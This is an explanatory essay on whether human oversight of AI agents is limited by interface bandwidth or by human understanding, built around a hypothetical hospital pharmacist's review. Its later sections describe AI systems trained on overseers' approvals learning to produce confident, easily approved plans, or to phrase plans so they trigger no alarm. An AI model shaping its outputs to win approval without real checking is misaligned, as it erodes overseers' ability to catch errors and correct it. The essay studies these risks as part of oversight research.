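# Whether human oversight of AI is limited by channel bandwidth or by comprehension

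## What an overseer has to do, step by step

An overseer is a person with the authority to watch, check, correct or stop an AI system's work. Much of AI governance relies on this kind of human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what the Act expects an overseer to be able to do: watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, override or reverse them where necessary, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

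These duties were lighter when a system produced one prediction or risk score at a time. In an AI agent, a language model picks a step, carries it out with software tools and uses the result to pick the next, sometimes for hours and sometimes alongside many other agents. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them. If that gap keeps widening, it ends in exclusion, where people no longer have a real effect on what AI systems do, even if they formally approve it.

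One view is that overseers fall behind because of the channel, meaning everything that carries information between a person and a machine, whether screen, keyboard, voice or implant. On this view, typing, speech and screens carry too little, so faster interfaces could keep people in the loop. The most ambitious of these is the brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that connects a person to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. The rival view is that overseers are limited by understanding, judgment and attention, which no interface speeds up.

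Writers on governance tend to name both obstacles without saying which one limits oversight. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, mentions the superhuman speed and scale of agents separately from how little anyone understands of their reasoning. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, call the first problem "oversight saturation" and the second "oversight illegibility". Those labels don't settle the dispute, because either a slow screen or slow thinking can saturate a reviewer. Telling the two causes apart requires following a single piece of work through its check and timing each step.

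### One piece of work, from screen to reply

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent at a hospital drafts a 2,400-word proposal overnight to change how the pharmacy software warns about dangerous drug combinations. A pharmacist has the authority to approve, correct or reject it, and nothing changes until she answers.

The proposal first has to reach the pharmacist's screen. Bandwidth is the amount of information a channel can carry per second, measured in bits. A bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. As plain text, the proposal is about 14,400 characters, or at most about 115,000 bits. A connection of 100 million bits per second delivers that in about a thousandth of a second. So if the channel has a bottleneck, it lies between the screen and the pharmacist, whose eyes and fingers work at far lower rates.

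Next she has to take in the text, which requires attention, the limited ability to concentrate on some things at the expense of others. Her case is easy because a finished document doesn't change while she reads it. Someone who watches an agent live has to follow its reasoning text, its choice of tools, the settings it passes to them, its changing plans and its exchanges with other software. Mitchell and colleagues describe this material as dense, rapid and scattered across components that can change or disappear. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must click through one permission request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. An overseer in that state misses information even though the channel has delivered all of it.

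After perceiving an output, the overseer has to comprehend it, which means knowing what it does, why, and what would follow from it, well enough to notice if it is wrong. The pharmacist needs to see why the agent dropped a particular warning and what would happen on the wards without it. The overseer also has to work out what kind of statement each passage of generated text is before choosing a standard to hold it to, whereas someone reading a thermometer already knows that the number is a temperature. If the proposal includes a claim that the old rule set off forty false alarms a day, that figure could be a count from the logs, an estimate or an invention. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that face a flood of AI-assisted submissions, calls this sorting "triage".

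Then she judges whether a reported fact is true, an inference is plausible or a calculation is correct. The evidence is often elsewhere, so she opens the alarm logs, looks up two of the drug pairs and tries the new rule on last month's prescriptions. Overseeing an agent in the middle of a task is more demanding. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the overseer has to assess each decision as an expert in the task would and foresee unintended results, while keeping the agent's goal, plan, current state and earlier actions in mind.

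Finally, she sends a reply, which is 60 words long and approves the change with one correction. In other settings the response is a reasoned rejection or a software patch. Naito argues that better AI does not reduce this work, because more accepted outputs mean more responses. The overseer must also be able to enforce the reply. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to have the power to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and roll back its actions, as well as to approve them.

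Latency, the delay between an event and the response to it, matters most here. If the proposal sits for three hours before the pharmacist opens it, the latency is those three hours plus the time she works on it, and a faster interface can shorten only her working time. Reid and colleagues therefore advise organisations to track the age of the approval queue as well as the time reviewers spend on each item. Long latency only delays a proposal that can't proceed without approval, but it can do much more harm when an agent is already acting, because, as *Regulating AI Agents* warns, some consequential actions may be impossible to reverse.

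### The time budget

Leaving the queue aside, the time for one check has three parts:

T = T_in + T_think + T_out

T_in is the time an overseer needs to take in the work, T_think is the time to understand and judge it, and T_out is the time to send the reply. If an overseer reads 2,400 words at 240 words a minute (10 minutes), spends 30 minutes checking and thinking, and types a 60-word reply at 40 words a minute (1.5 minutes), the total is 41.5 minutes.

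If a better channel made typing instant, the task would still take 40 minutes, a saving of less than 4%. A perfect interface that removed all the reading and typing time would leave 30 minutes, making the pharmacist 1.38 times as fast as before. No interface could do better on these numbers, because the largest possible speedup is T divided by T_think. The result depends heavily on how long she spends thinking. The same perfect interface would make her 3.3 times as fast if she thought for only 5 minutes, but 1.1 times as fast if she thought for two hours.

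Over a working day, the budget determines review capacity, the amount of AI work a person can check in a given time at a stated level of reliability. Naito writes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where the number of outputs (V) times the reviewer time each one needs (L) must not exceed the reviewer time available (C). Naito presents this as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, but for one person it is close to arithmetic. An eight-hour day has 480 minutes, enough for eleven proposals at 41.5 minutes each or sixteen at 30. If agents send the pharmacist a hundred proposals a day, she can properly check about 12% of them now and 16% with the perfect interface.

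The words "at a stated level of reliability" matter in that definition because the pharmacist could double her output by thinking half as long, and the count of finished reviews would not show the drop in reliability. Naito cites evidence of this from patent offices. When a promotion cuts the hours examiners get for each application, they search less and grant more, and the patents they grant are less valid on average.

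Setting a reliability target and then counting the reviews needed to reach it gives a better measure of an overseer's workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) does this with an evaluation called READY. Two AI systems differed in accuracy by 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone, but to reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 41.5 minutes per review, a thousand tasks would require 271 hours of review for the first system and 205 for the second. A change in the AI system can therefore save an overseer as much time as a change in the interface, even when the system's unaided accuracy barely changes.

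### Where reading ends and thinking begins

The example counts the 10 minutes of reading as channel time, but people think while they read. Reading and thinking are hard to separate in this way throughout the dispute.

The speed is realistic. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found an average of 238 words a minute for silent reading of English non-fiction, with most adults between 175 and 300. It is less clear what sets that speed. Some of the old tests that Brysbaert reviews come close to an overseer's job, since readers had to find and mark an awkward word that spoiled each paragraph. Students managed about 309 words a minute on one test with easy, primary-school text. On another with college-level text, students managed 154 in 1928 and 130 in 1978. The channel was the same each time, print on paper. The tests also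 differed in length and layout, so text difficulty may not explain the whole drop. At those speeds, the pharmacist's 2,400 words would take 8 to 18 minutes.

People seem to read and listen best at similar rates, which suggests a limit somewhere beyond both the eyes and the ears. Eye movements could in principle explain the ordinary reading rate. The eyes stop about four times a second and take in some seven letters clearly at each stop, or 280 words a minute, which is close to the rate at which people actually read. If that were the whole explanation, a display that removed the need for eye movements would speed up reading. But listening involves no such stops, and its best rate appears to be about the same. In an experiment that Brysbaert describes, people heard or read 100-word passages at about 80 to 500 words a minute and absorbed the most per minute at around 300 either way. Other studies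 put the best listening rate lower, one of them at 200, but *A Lingering Question Addressed* compared reading and listening rates directly and found them highly similar.

Research on speed reading supports the same conclusion. *So much to read, so little time* (2016), a review by the psychologist Keith Rayner and colleagues, attributes reading speed mainly to language skill. Apps that flash one word at a time eliminate the eye movements readers use to go back to material they have not properly processed. Elizabeth Schotter, who co-wrote the review, told Medical Xpress (2016) that speeding up the input without making the language easier would have "limited efficacy".

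Timing reviewers alone can't separate channel time from comprehension time. One workable test is to improve the channel, keep the document the same, and count the errors that reviewers catch. Any time saved without catching fewer errors was channel time. If half of the pharmacist's reading time turns out to be thinking, a perfect interface makes her 1.19 times as fast, not 1.38. If all of it is thinking, the interface can eliminate only the typing, which makes her 1.04 times as fast.

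The correction can also go the other way. She spends some of her 30 minutes of "checking and thinking" finding the right log and waiting for it to open. If that takes half the time, a perfect interface would leave only 15 minutes and make her almost 2.8 times as fast. The search can be harder in systems of many agents. Reid and colleagues note that the reasoning behind a decision may be spread across several agents and handoffs, so that no single log contains it. They suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct finished work, then measuring how accurate they are and how long comprehension takes. The line between channel and comprehension is still blurred, because a tool that fetches the right log improves the channel, but if it also summarises the log, it does some of the understanding.

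### Ten thousand agents

The pharmacist reviews one document from one agent, but the scale can be much larger. In September 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. It proved that they can, under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reported that roughly 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for about 88 hours. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) puts the volume at 2.7 million messages and around 130 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces.

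A token is about three-quarters of an English word, by a common rule of thumb. At 240 words a minute, about 77,000 people would have had to read without a break to keep up with that output. The agents sent one another about 21,000 messages in the 41.5 minutes the pharmacist spends on her proposal. With the perfect interface, she would finish in the time they took to send 15,000.

People didn't have to read all of it. They needed to check only the result, a 166-page proof, and software could help. After the 88 hours, OpenAI spent another 17 translating the proof into Lean, a language in which software checks every step of an argument, and running the check. Understanding the proof took longer. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof but could learn little from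 it. James Maynard of Oxford called it "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the text, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine. The pages had reached these readers in moments, so a rewrite would help them but faster delivery would not. However, one proof at the edge of mathematics is weak evidence about ordinary review, and there is no equivalent of Lean for checking a hospital's warning rules.

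Researchers need to find out how much of the time spent on a check a better interface saves when reviewers still catch the same errors. If it saves most of the time, the money should go into better displays, speech, eye tracking and eventually brain implants, and overseers could cover several times as much work as they do today. If it saves little, the money would do more good in agents that write for their readers, expert reviewers with enough time, machines that help with understanding, and limits on how much work reaches a person. The size of the gain matters more because AI systems keep getting faster, so a fixed improvement on the human side will keep pace with them only for a limited time.

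## The case that the channel is the limit

Elon Musk is the best-known advocate of the view that a slow channel limits people's influence over AI. He has a commercial interest in that view because he co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants. He made the argument at length in a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He was talking about alignment, which means getting AI systems to act on what people want, and said little about checking their work. But the argument also applies to oversight, because an overseer who can't tell a system what she wants can't correct it either.

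### A slow speaker and a fast listener

Musk argues that people communicate at an average of less than one bit per second, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces 86,400 tokens in a day. His calculation counts each token as one bit, but most words carry several. If English carries about one bit per character, a common estimate, a person would need about 14,000 words a day to average one bit per second, and some talkative people reach that. So Musk is roughly right, but only because his average includes sleep and silence. The pharmacist sends about 4 bits per second while she types her 60-word reply. In a September 2026 interview, Musk also gave a peak rate for humans of about 100 bits per second, compared with trillions for computers, according to a Chinese report, 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026).

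Musk adds that speech loses much of what the speaker means. A speaker has to guess what is in the listener's mind, compress a concept into a few syllables and hope that the listener reconstructs something close to it. A large vocabulary helps because one exact word can replace ten simple ones, and he thinks memes work the same way. These shortcuts work only if the listener already has the idea. That is a problem for the channel view, because the same number of bits conveys more to a person who understands more.

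A slow channel also causes delay. Musk says even a friendly AI would get bored while a person tried to "spit out a few words". If one side communicates at terabits (trillions of bits) per second and the other at a few bits, he says, "it's like talking to a tree". Delay matters even if the AI can't feel boredom, because waiting costs money, and an organisation that loses hours to every approval has a reason to drop the approvals. A faster channel might make human oversight cheap enough to keep.

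Musk also has to explain why a far more capable machine would listen to people at all. He suggests that humans could be "a source of will". In his account, the brain's limbic system supplies basic wants, and the cortex, which plans and reasons, is much smarter but spends most of its effort satisfying them. Phones and computers form a third layer that serves the other two. A benign AI would extend this chain by satisfying wants that begin in people. Its greater intelligence would be no obstacle, because the cortex already serves something less intelligent than itself.

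For that to work, the wants have to reach the machine. Musk therefore concludes that a much higher output rate would "better align collective human will with AI". He thinks output could rise a thousandfold to a millionfold, though he doesn't call this a "panacea". He expected implants to reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit (a million bits) per second within five years, by 2029. At that rate, the pharmacist could send the whole 2,400-word proposal in about a tenth of a second. Jin (2026) reports in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* that Neuralink's users can now move a cursor faster than able-bodied people, but moving a cursor takes nowhere near a megabit per second.

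The weakest step in the argument is the inference that if an AI knows what people want, they can control it. Musk no longer seems to believe this. In the September interview he still said that anything that speeds up human communication improves alignment between people and machines. A month later, according to a Chinese account of another interview, 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he considered full human control unworkable once machines think and improve far faster than biology allows. If he is right, a wider channel could at most help AI serve people well, but would not let them supervise it.

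### Better tools for thinking

The idea is much older than brain implants. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a close partnership between people and computers, at a time when most computers had no better way to communicate with people than an electric typewriter. He described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices", although their nervous systems do many things in parallel. He thought displays and controls were the least advanced part of computing for his purposes.

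Licklider had some evidence that better equipment would help. In the spring and summer of 1957, he recorded what he did during the hours he counted as work. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. Once, he took several hours to convert six sets of measurements into a comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know.

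That 85% is the figure that most favours the channel view. Suppose the same share of the pharmacist's 30 minutes of checking and thinking is really preparation. If a machine did all of it, and a perfect interface removed the reading and typing time, she would need only 4.5 minutes per proposal. Working nine times as fast, she could properly check all hundred of the day's proposals instead of eleven.

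However, Licklider studied only himself, and search engines and spreadsheets have since taken over much of the work he recorded. A wider channel also wouldn't convert six sets of measurements. A machine has to do that, and if the machine is an AI, the pharmacist would be relying on one AI to prepare the evidence she uses to check another. Licklider expected computers to eventually outdo the brain at most tasks. He saw the partnership, in which people would set the goals and evaluate the results, as a temporary arrangement that might last 10 years or 500.

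Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart went further in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), arguing that a person's entire effect on the world depends on what passes through "limited motor channels" and that intelligence was unlikely to be what held people back. To see what a worse channel would do, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to copy a passage with it. His writing was slower and less precise, it got bigger when he hurried, and copying the passage a second time tired his hand and arm. He suspected that people who had only such pencils would keep different records and attempt fewer long arguments on paper, so that in time their language and thinking would differ from ours. He hoped computers would have the opposite effect, by rearranging a text or drawing a new view of a problem for each question, in whatever form the person would grasp fastest.

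Engelbart's argument is the best reply to the time budget in the previous section, which keeps thinking time fixed while reading and typing get faster. If he is right, a better channel shortens the thinking too. But his brick experiment showed only that people write more slowly with an unwieldy pencil, and the effects on thought were conjecture. A keyboard is also a much smaller handicap than a brick, so replacing it with an implant should gain much less. The improvements Engelbart wanted came from showing people better-organised material, which supports improving displays and explanations more than raising the bit rate.

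### What the backers of brain interfaces expect

Merge Labs, a start-up that wants to connect people with AI, raised $252 million in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). Its work is at a very early stage, and it is exploring ultrasound and proteins that strengthen the signals from neurons, rather than the implanted electrodes that Neuralink uses. Co-founder Mikhail Shapiro told Core Memory, in *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, that the company aims to reach the brain at "larger bandwidth" without putting anything invasive into its tissue.

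OpenAI was one of the investors in Merge, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded in a personal capacity, so it was not a neutral judge. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) justifies the investment mainly on the grounds that technology becomes more powerful and useful whenever people can express their intentions more directly. OpenAI expects BCIs to give anyone a natural way to use AI, but it did not claim that they would help people check what AI does.

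OpenAI also expects AI to help by inferring a person's intent from limited and noisy brain signals. That could make an interface feel much faster than it is. If a decoder turns a faint signal into a complete sentence, most of the information in the sentence comes from the decoder's guess about the person. Phones already do this on a small scale when they complete a word. An overseer would also have to confirm that the system received the correction she meant.

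A group of researchers had already looked for safety uses of such devices. In January 2023, 16 technical researchers and specialists held a two-hour workshop, and *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* reports what they came up with. They sorted their ideas into six groups:

- recording brain activity to extract human knowledge and values that text and images miss;
- enhancing people, for example by linking the brains of AI researchers so that they cooperate better;
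- studying how people form values, so that developers can train AI to form them in a similar way;
- "cyborgism", which interleaves human and AI thinking;
- emulating whole human brains on computers;
- using brain signals as a reward signal, the score that an AI learns to raise during training.

Most of these would move information from people's heads into machines, and none was mainly a way to show an overseer more of what an AI is doing. Of the six approaches, the ones participants expected to help most were also the ones they ranked least feasible and slowest to develop. Cyborgism was an exception, since they thought it would be slow and difficult without helping much. They also worried that the hardware would arrive after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. The rankings deserve little weight because they are the opinions of a few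 people after two hours.

The worry about timing has better support. A comment below the workshop report cites Stevenson and Kording's estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubled about every 7.4 years over about 60 years. To meet Musk's forecast from a start of 10 bits per second, the bit rate would have to double about every three and a half months, some 25 times as fast. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because better decoding can get more bits out of the same neurons, but the forecast still requires a very sharp break with the past.

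### Commands, displays and preferences

People who call for more bandwidth may want faster output, so that humans can send commands and corrections sooner; faster input, so that humans can take in more of what the AI does; or a richer readout of preferences, so that the AI learns what humans want without being told in words. Only faster input directly helps an overseer check the AI's work.

Musk's argument is mainly about output. Instant output would barely speed up the pharmacist's short approval, but it would save more time if she had to write a long correction. If she rewrote half of the proposal, writing 1,200 words at 40 words a minute would take 30 minutes of a 70-minute job, so instant output would make her 1.75 times as fast. A choice between "stop" and "carry on" is at most one bit, which an ordinary button can send. Latency matters more for that kind of command. Musk predicted in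 2024 that an implant user would beat a professional gamer within a year or two because of faster reactions, but a faster reaction helps an overseer only after she has noticed that something is wrong.

Musk concedes that slow output may have a benefit, because people who can say only a few things have to work out what matters most. He thinks they would probably become "far more verbose" at a higher data rate. He compares this to software. His first computer had 8 kilobytes of memory, so he thought about every byte, while a phone app that only displays a greeting now takes up megabytes. He would still choose the modern computer. For an overseer, though, putting a correction into words can be part of the check. If the pharmacist discovers halfway through her rewrite that the new rule fails for patients with kidney disease, she spent some of her typing time thinking, and an implant wouldn't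 remove the need for that.

If faster input let the pharmacist take in the proposal instantly, she would still spend 30 minutes checking it and 1.5 minutes typing. The total of 31.5 minutes would make her 1.32 times as fast. Musk says less about input, although Neuralink is developing an implant called Blindsight that sends images straight to the visual cortex of blind people. He expects it to start at low resolution and eventually surpass the human eye. But sharper vision wouldn't help the pharmacist much, because her eyes can already take in a page far faster than she can read it.

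His second concession weakens the case more. Musk said that when people communicate with each other through implants, the listener would need one too, because someone without it couldn't absorb the signals fast enough. In oversight, the AI does most of the talking and the person is the listener. A second implant would help only if the listener's difficulty is getting the signal into the brain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long argued that the difficulty is making sense of it. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister go further and estimate the speed of human thought itself at about 10 bits per second.

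A more detailed readout of people's preferences could reduce the number of mistakes that reach an overseer. If it had shown the hospital's agent which warnings pharmacists would never give up, the agent might not have proposed dropping one. The AI's work would be safer, but overseers would be no better at finding the mistakes that remained.

Some of the workshop's participants wanted to use preferences for checking as well. An AI could describe a possible action, read people's reactions from their brains and proceed only if they approved. A commenter on the workshop report suggested a simpler version that collects coarse signs of fear or disgust from several people at once, perhaps using only a smartwatch that measures the skin. The commenter thought such signals might be more trustworthy than feedback from another AI, and noted that researchers could test this with existing devices. The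 idea is promising partly because it needs so little bandwidth. A follow-up group at the Foresight Institute proposed training a model on human brain data to stand in for human evaluation, though it also listed a lack of testable hypotheses among the field's problems.

All these schemes can convey an overseer's judgment, but none can supply the understanding it depends on. People react to what they believe an action will do, so if the pharmacist doesn't realise that a proposal removes a vital warning, she feels no alarm, and even a perfect recording of her brain would show none. An AI that learned from such recordings might also learn to describe its plans in ways that don't worry anyone.

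### Errors caught per hour

If the channel really is the limit, a wider channel should help overseers catch more errors, and in proportion. The number of errors that one person catches in an hour is

D = e × p × 60 / T

where e is the average number of errors in each piece of work, p is the share of them that the overseer catches, and T is the time for one check in minutes. Suppose every proposal contains one error and the pharmacist catches 80% of them. At 41.5 minutes per proposal, she catches 1.16 errors an hour.

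Suppose a new interface doubles the speed of the channel in both directions and she still catches 80%. If the channel limits the speed of the whole check, including thinking, her time per proposal halves. If it limits only reading and typing, those 11.5 minutes fall to 5.75 and the 30 minutes of thinking don't change.

| | Minutes per proposal | Errors caught per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Present interface | 41.5 | 1.16 |
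| Doubled speed, channel limits only reading and typing | 35.75 | 1.34 |
| Doubled speed, channel limits the whole check | 20.75 | 2.31 |

The test described in the previous section, run on documents with planted errors, could settle the question for a given kind of work, because a gain of 16% is easy to distinguish from a gain of 100%. The experimenters would have to count false alarms too, because an overseer who rejected everything would catch every error. If they rewrote the document or added a diagram, they would be testing Engelbart's claim about better presentation, and a large gain would be little evidence for or against Musk's claim that the raw rate is too low.

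The number of errors an overseer catches can't rise in proportion to bandwidth indefinitely. Musk hopes for at least a thousandfold increase in output. If input and output both improved that much and detection rose in proportion, the pharmacist would catch an error about every three seconds, each in a different 2,400-word document. But if she needs 30 minutes to think about each proposal, she can't catch more than 1.6 errors an hour, however fast the interface is. A more defensible claim is that detection rises with bandwidth until thinking takes up most of the time. Whether a faster interface is worth building then depends on how close overseers already are to that point.

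## The case that understanding is the limit

The best-known argument against wider channels comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom thought brain-computer interfaces were an unlikely route to something far more intelligent than people. *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists his reasons: implants carry serious health risks, the brain's existing ways of taking in and sending out information are hard to beat, and brains are "probably bottlenecked in other ways anyway". Bostrom cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a control group on verbal fluency, attention and memory. Healthy people would want a large benefit in return for taking those risks, and he thought they could get most of it by looking at an ordinary computer.

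The part of his argument that matters for oversight has four steps:

1. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is highly adapted to extracting meaning from them.
2. Sending more would barely speed up thinking or learning unless the machinery that makes sense of the information improved too.
3. That machinery is almost the whole brain.
4. Anyone who could build a replacement for almost the whole brain could build human-level AI, and would have no need to put it inside a skull.

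### From the eye to the whole brain

The figure for the eye may be too high, but that hardly matters. *The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's intrinsic activity, estimates that about 1 million bits per second leave the retina, only 10,000 reach the input layer of the visual cortex, and conscious awareness handles 100 or fewer. Even at 10,000 bits per second, the pharmacist's proposal would get through in about 12 seconds, but she takes ten minutes to read it. The comparison does overstate how fast the eye delivers text, because the eye carries pictures, and a picture of a page takes far more bits than the words on it. An implant with a better code for text might therefore deliver words faster than the eye can.

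Displays that flash one word at a time, like the speed-reading apps mentioned earlier, already do this. *Perceptual and Cognitive Factors Imposing "Speed Limits" on Reading Rate* cites work by Potter in which people still read and recalled words very well at 12 per second, or 720 a minute, three times the ordinary rate. But these tests typically use streams of four to eight words, and other researchers suggest that such speeds harm comprehension of a text. Speed-reading courses show the same trade-off. In *Reading Speed, Comprehension and Eye Movements While Reading Japanese Novels*, trainees of one speed-reading method understood sentences poorly, although one trained reader was faster than untrained people and scored almost as well. So Bostrom seems to be right that faster delivery adds little, except perhaps for exceptional readers. Even if the pharmacist could read at 720 words a minute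 and lose nothing, the time for her check would only fall from 41.5 minutes to about 35.

The claim that almost the whole brain would need an upgrade is weaker. Yue, Newton and Marois (2025), in *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking*, scanned 26 people who had learned two simple tasks: looking at a particular place on a screen for each of eight sounds, and pressing a particular key for each of eight colours. People responded to the second signal in about 1.07 seconds when it came 1.5 seconds after the first, but took 1.61 seconds when it came only 0.3 seconds after. The sensory areas handled the two tasks largely in parallel, but a network in the frontal and parietal lobes handled them one after the other. For choices like these, the delay arises in that network, working with the areas that control movement.

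Changing one part of the brain may also help a little. In an experiment with 178 people, *Stimulating prefrontal cortex facilitates training transfer by increasing representational overlap* found that applying a weak current to the front of the brain during multitasking training made the training's benefits carry over to a visual search task. Bostrom therefore probably overstates how much of the brain an engineer would have to improve before people gained anything. But finding a shape on a screen is much simpler than understanding a hospital's warning rules. The pharmacist also draws on language, memory and years of experience with patients, so a faster decision network might let her choose sooner without understanding any more.

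Bostrom's last step works if the goal is more intelligence from any source, but oversight requires a person who understands. If a prosthesis did the pharmacist's understanding for her, the hospital would have a second AI system that someone would need to check.

### Bonobos with implants

The neuroscientist Mijail Serruya makes a similar case from evolution in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, an essay responding to investors who are betting on brain implants for consumers. He writes that "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo." Serruya points out that bonobos and humans already have much the same channels, with similar eyes, ears, hand movements and vocal ranges. But human brains have a more elaborate prefrontal cortex, a larger cerebellum and circuits specialised for language.

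The comparison shows that similar channels can serve very different minds, so bandwidth can't explain why people understand more than bonobos do. But bandwidth can still hold a person back. A paralysed pharmacist who could answer only by blinking would understand the proposal but would be a very slow overseer. Serruya still wants to augment the brain, using an artificial system with circuits like the brain's own that would develop alongside it over time. That is closer to Bostrom's whole-brain prosthesis than to a faster connection.

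People who think understanding is the limit have different obstacles in mind. Some mean that a person can follow only one train of thought at a time. Others mean that understanding depends on knowledge that takes years to acquire, or that people's judgment and vigilance decline as they tire. The distinction matters in practice because a hospital that hires more staff may solve one of these problems but not another.

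### One train of thought

Yue and colleagues note that people queue their decisions even when making two at once would be more efficient and earn them money. *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance* calls the bottleneck "virtually invincible".

Training helps, but only narrowly. In *Cognitive Capacity Limits Are Remediated by Practice-Induced Plasticity*, several days of practice reduced the performance loss from responding to a shape and a sound at the same time. *Dynamic, continuous multitasking training leads to task-specific improvements but does not transfer* found that people improved on the combination they practised but not on other tasks. An overseer rarely meets the same pair of decisions twice, so would gain little from such practice.

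Suppose an overseer watches ten agents on one screen and all ten raise an alarm at once. She can see every alarm, but she has to deal with them one at a time. The last agent waits nine seconds for her attention if each alarm needs a one-second choice, and an hour and a half if each needs ten minutes of thought. A wider channel would only add more alarms to the queue. Better tools could put the urgent ones first and hold the rest until she has finished with the current one.

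Adding overseers would help most, since ten people can follow ten trains of thought. This works well for ten separate proposals but less well for one large proposal, where an error may lie in how two parts fit together. If one reviewer reads only the page that removes a warning and another reads only the page that raises a dose, each could find nothing wrong.

### Knowledge that takes years

The pharmacist notices a missing warning because she knows what the two drugs do together. Learning that took her years, and it isn't clear that any interface could have made it much faster. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that stimulating the brain might speed up learning but could not install a skill such as playing the piano. The skill depends on the player's own hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting errors, so one pianist's brain activity would not fit another's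 body. But an overseer's knowledge is largely facts and concepts, and Jiang leaves open whether a device could write those directly. Bostrom doubted it because, as *SRG 4* summarises his view, each brain represents concepts in its own way, with no standard format for a download.

AI may also erode this knowledge. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a "Capability–Comprehension Gap", in which people produce better work with AI but come to understand the task less well. Someone who receives a finished answer doesn't have to decide which assumptions matter, look for missing evidence or test awkward cases, as they would if they built the solution themselves. They may stop checking once the answer sounds right. The AI's help hides the loss of understanding until something unusual happens and a person has to work out what went wrong.

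Lin and colleagues propose a minimum level of understanding for any job that involves oversight, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It requires a person to be able to do three things:

- verify an output, by finding unsupported steps and contradictions behind fluent language;
- reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure, without an automated summary;
- recognise when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and stop or escalate the work.

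Strength in one of these abilities does not make up for lacking another. The pharmacist might be excellent at spotting contradictions in a proposal, for example, and still approve one that should have gone to a kidney specialist. Lin and colleagues want employers to test these abilities without AI assistance, because people may no longer be able to reason when the assistance fails or is itself in dispute. In healthcare, they suggest giving staff patient charts with planted errors. If staff can't meet the standard, the organisation should redesign the system, change the person's role or give the responsibility to someone who can.

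They expect oversight to collapse abruptly below the threshold, but this is a conjecture. They illustrate the collapse with a diagram and don't measure where it happens in any job. The more modest claim, that a person can see an explanation without being able to reproduce it, is easier to accept. It also explains why they think transparency and an override button aren't enough, since the pharmacist can't sensibly override a plan she doesn't follow, however quickly the button responds.

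Training can supply missing knowledge, but it is slow, and on this account people have to keep practising without AI to retain what they learned. Hiring helps only if the new people already have the knowledge, since ten trainees can't replace one experienced pharmacist. Tools can look up a drug interaction in a second, but they are less help to someone who doesn't know to look it up.

### Attention that runs out

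Even an expert reviewing one proposal gets tired. Reid and colleagues warn that approval fatigue can progress until reviewers disengage altogether. Reviewers can be disengaged long before a failure gets through, so the problem may go unnoticed.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the damage lasts. When an agent does the searching, weighing and doubting, the person who approves its work gets less practice at all three. They trace the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 about an "irony of automation", in which the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare cases when the operator has to step in.

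They also describe how the damage could compound. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. A tired overseer tends to approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, so the next version may produce more of them, making it even easier to approve without thinking. This happens whenever training rewards approval and approval no longer reflects careful checking, even if neither the system nor its developers intend it.

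A loss of this kind could easily cancel out the gain from a better interface. With a perfect interface, the pharmacist would catch 1.6 errors an hour if she still noticed 80% of all errors. If years of relying on the agent cut that rate to 58%, she would catch 1.16 an hour, the same as she does today with a keyboard and screen.

Fatigue is the easiest of the three obstacles to relieve. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts for long-running work and regular practice without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output, so that an overseer who misses one can rest or retrain. Some of their other proposals deliberately slow the channel, adding delays that an engineer who believed the channel was the limit would remove. For instance, an overseer might have to write down her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question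 about what evidence would change her mind.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that people need the same weakened abilities to use an explanation, and that no interface alone can eliminate the fatigue of a long session.

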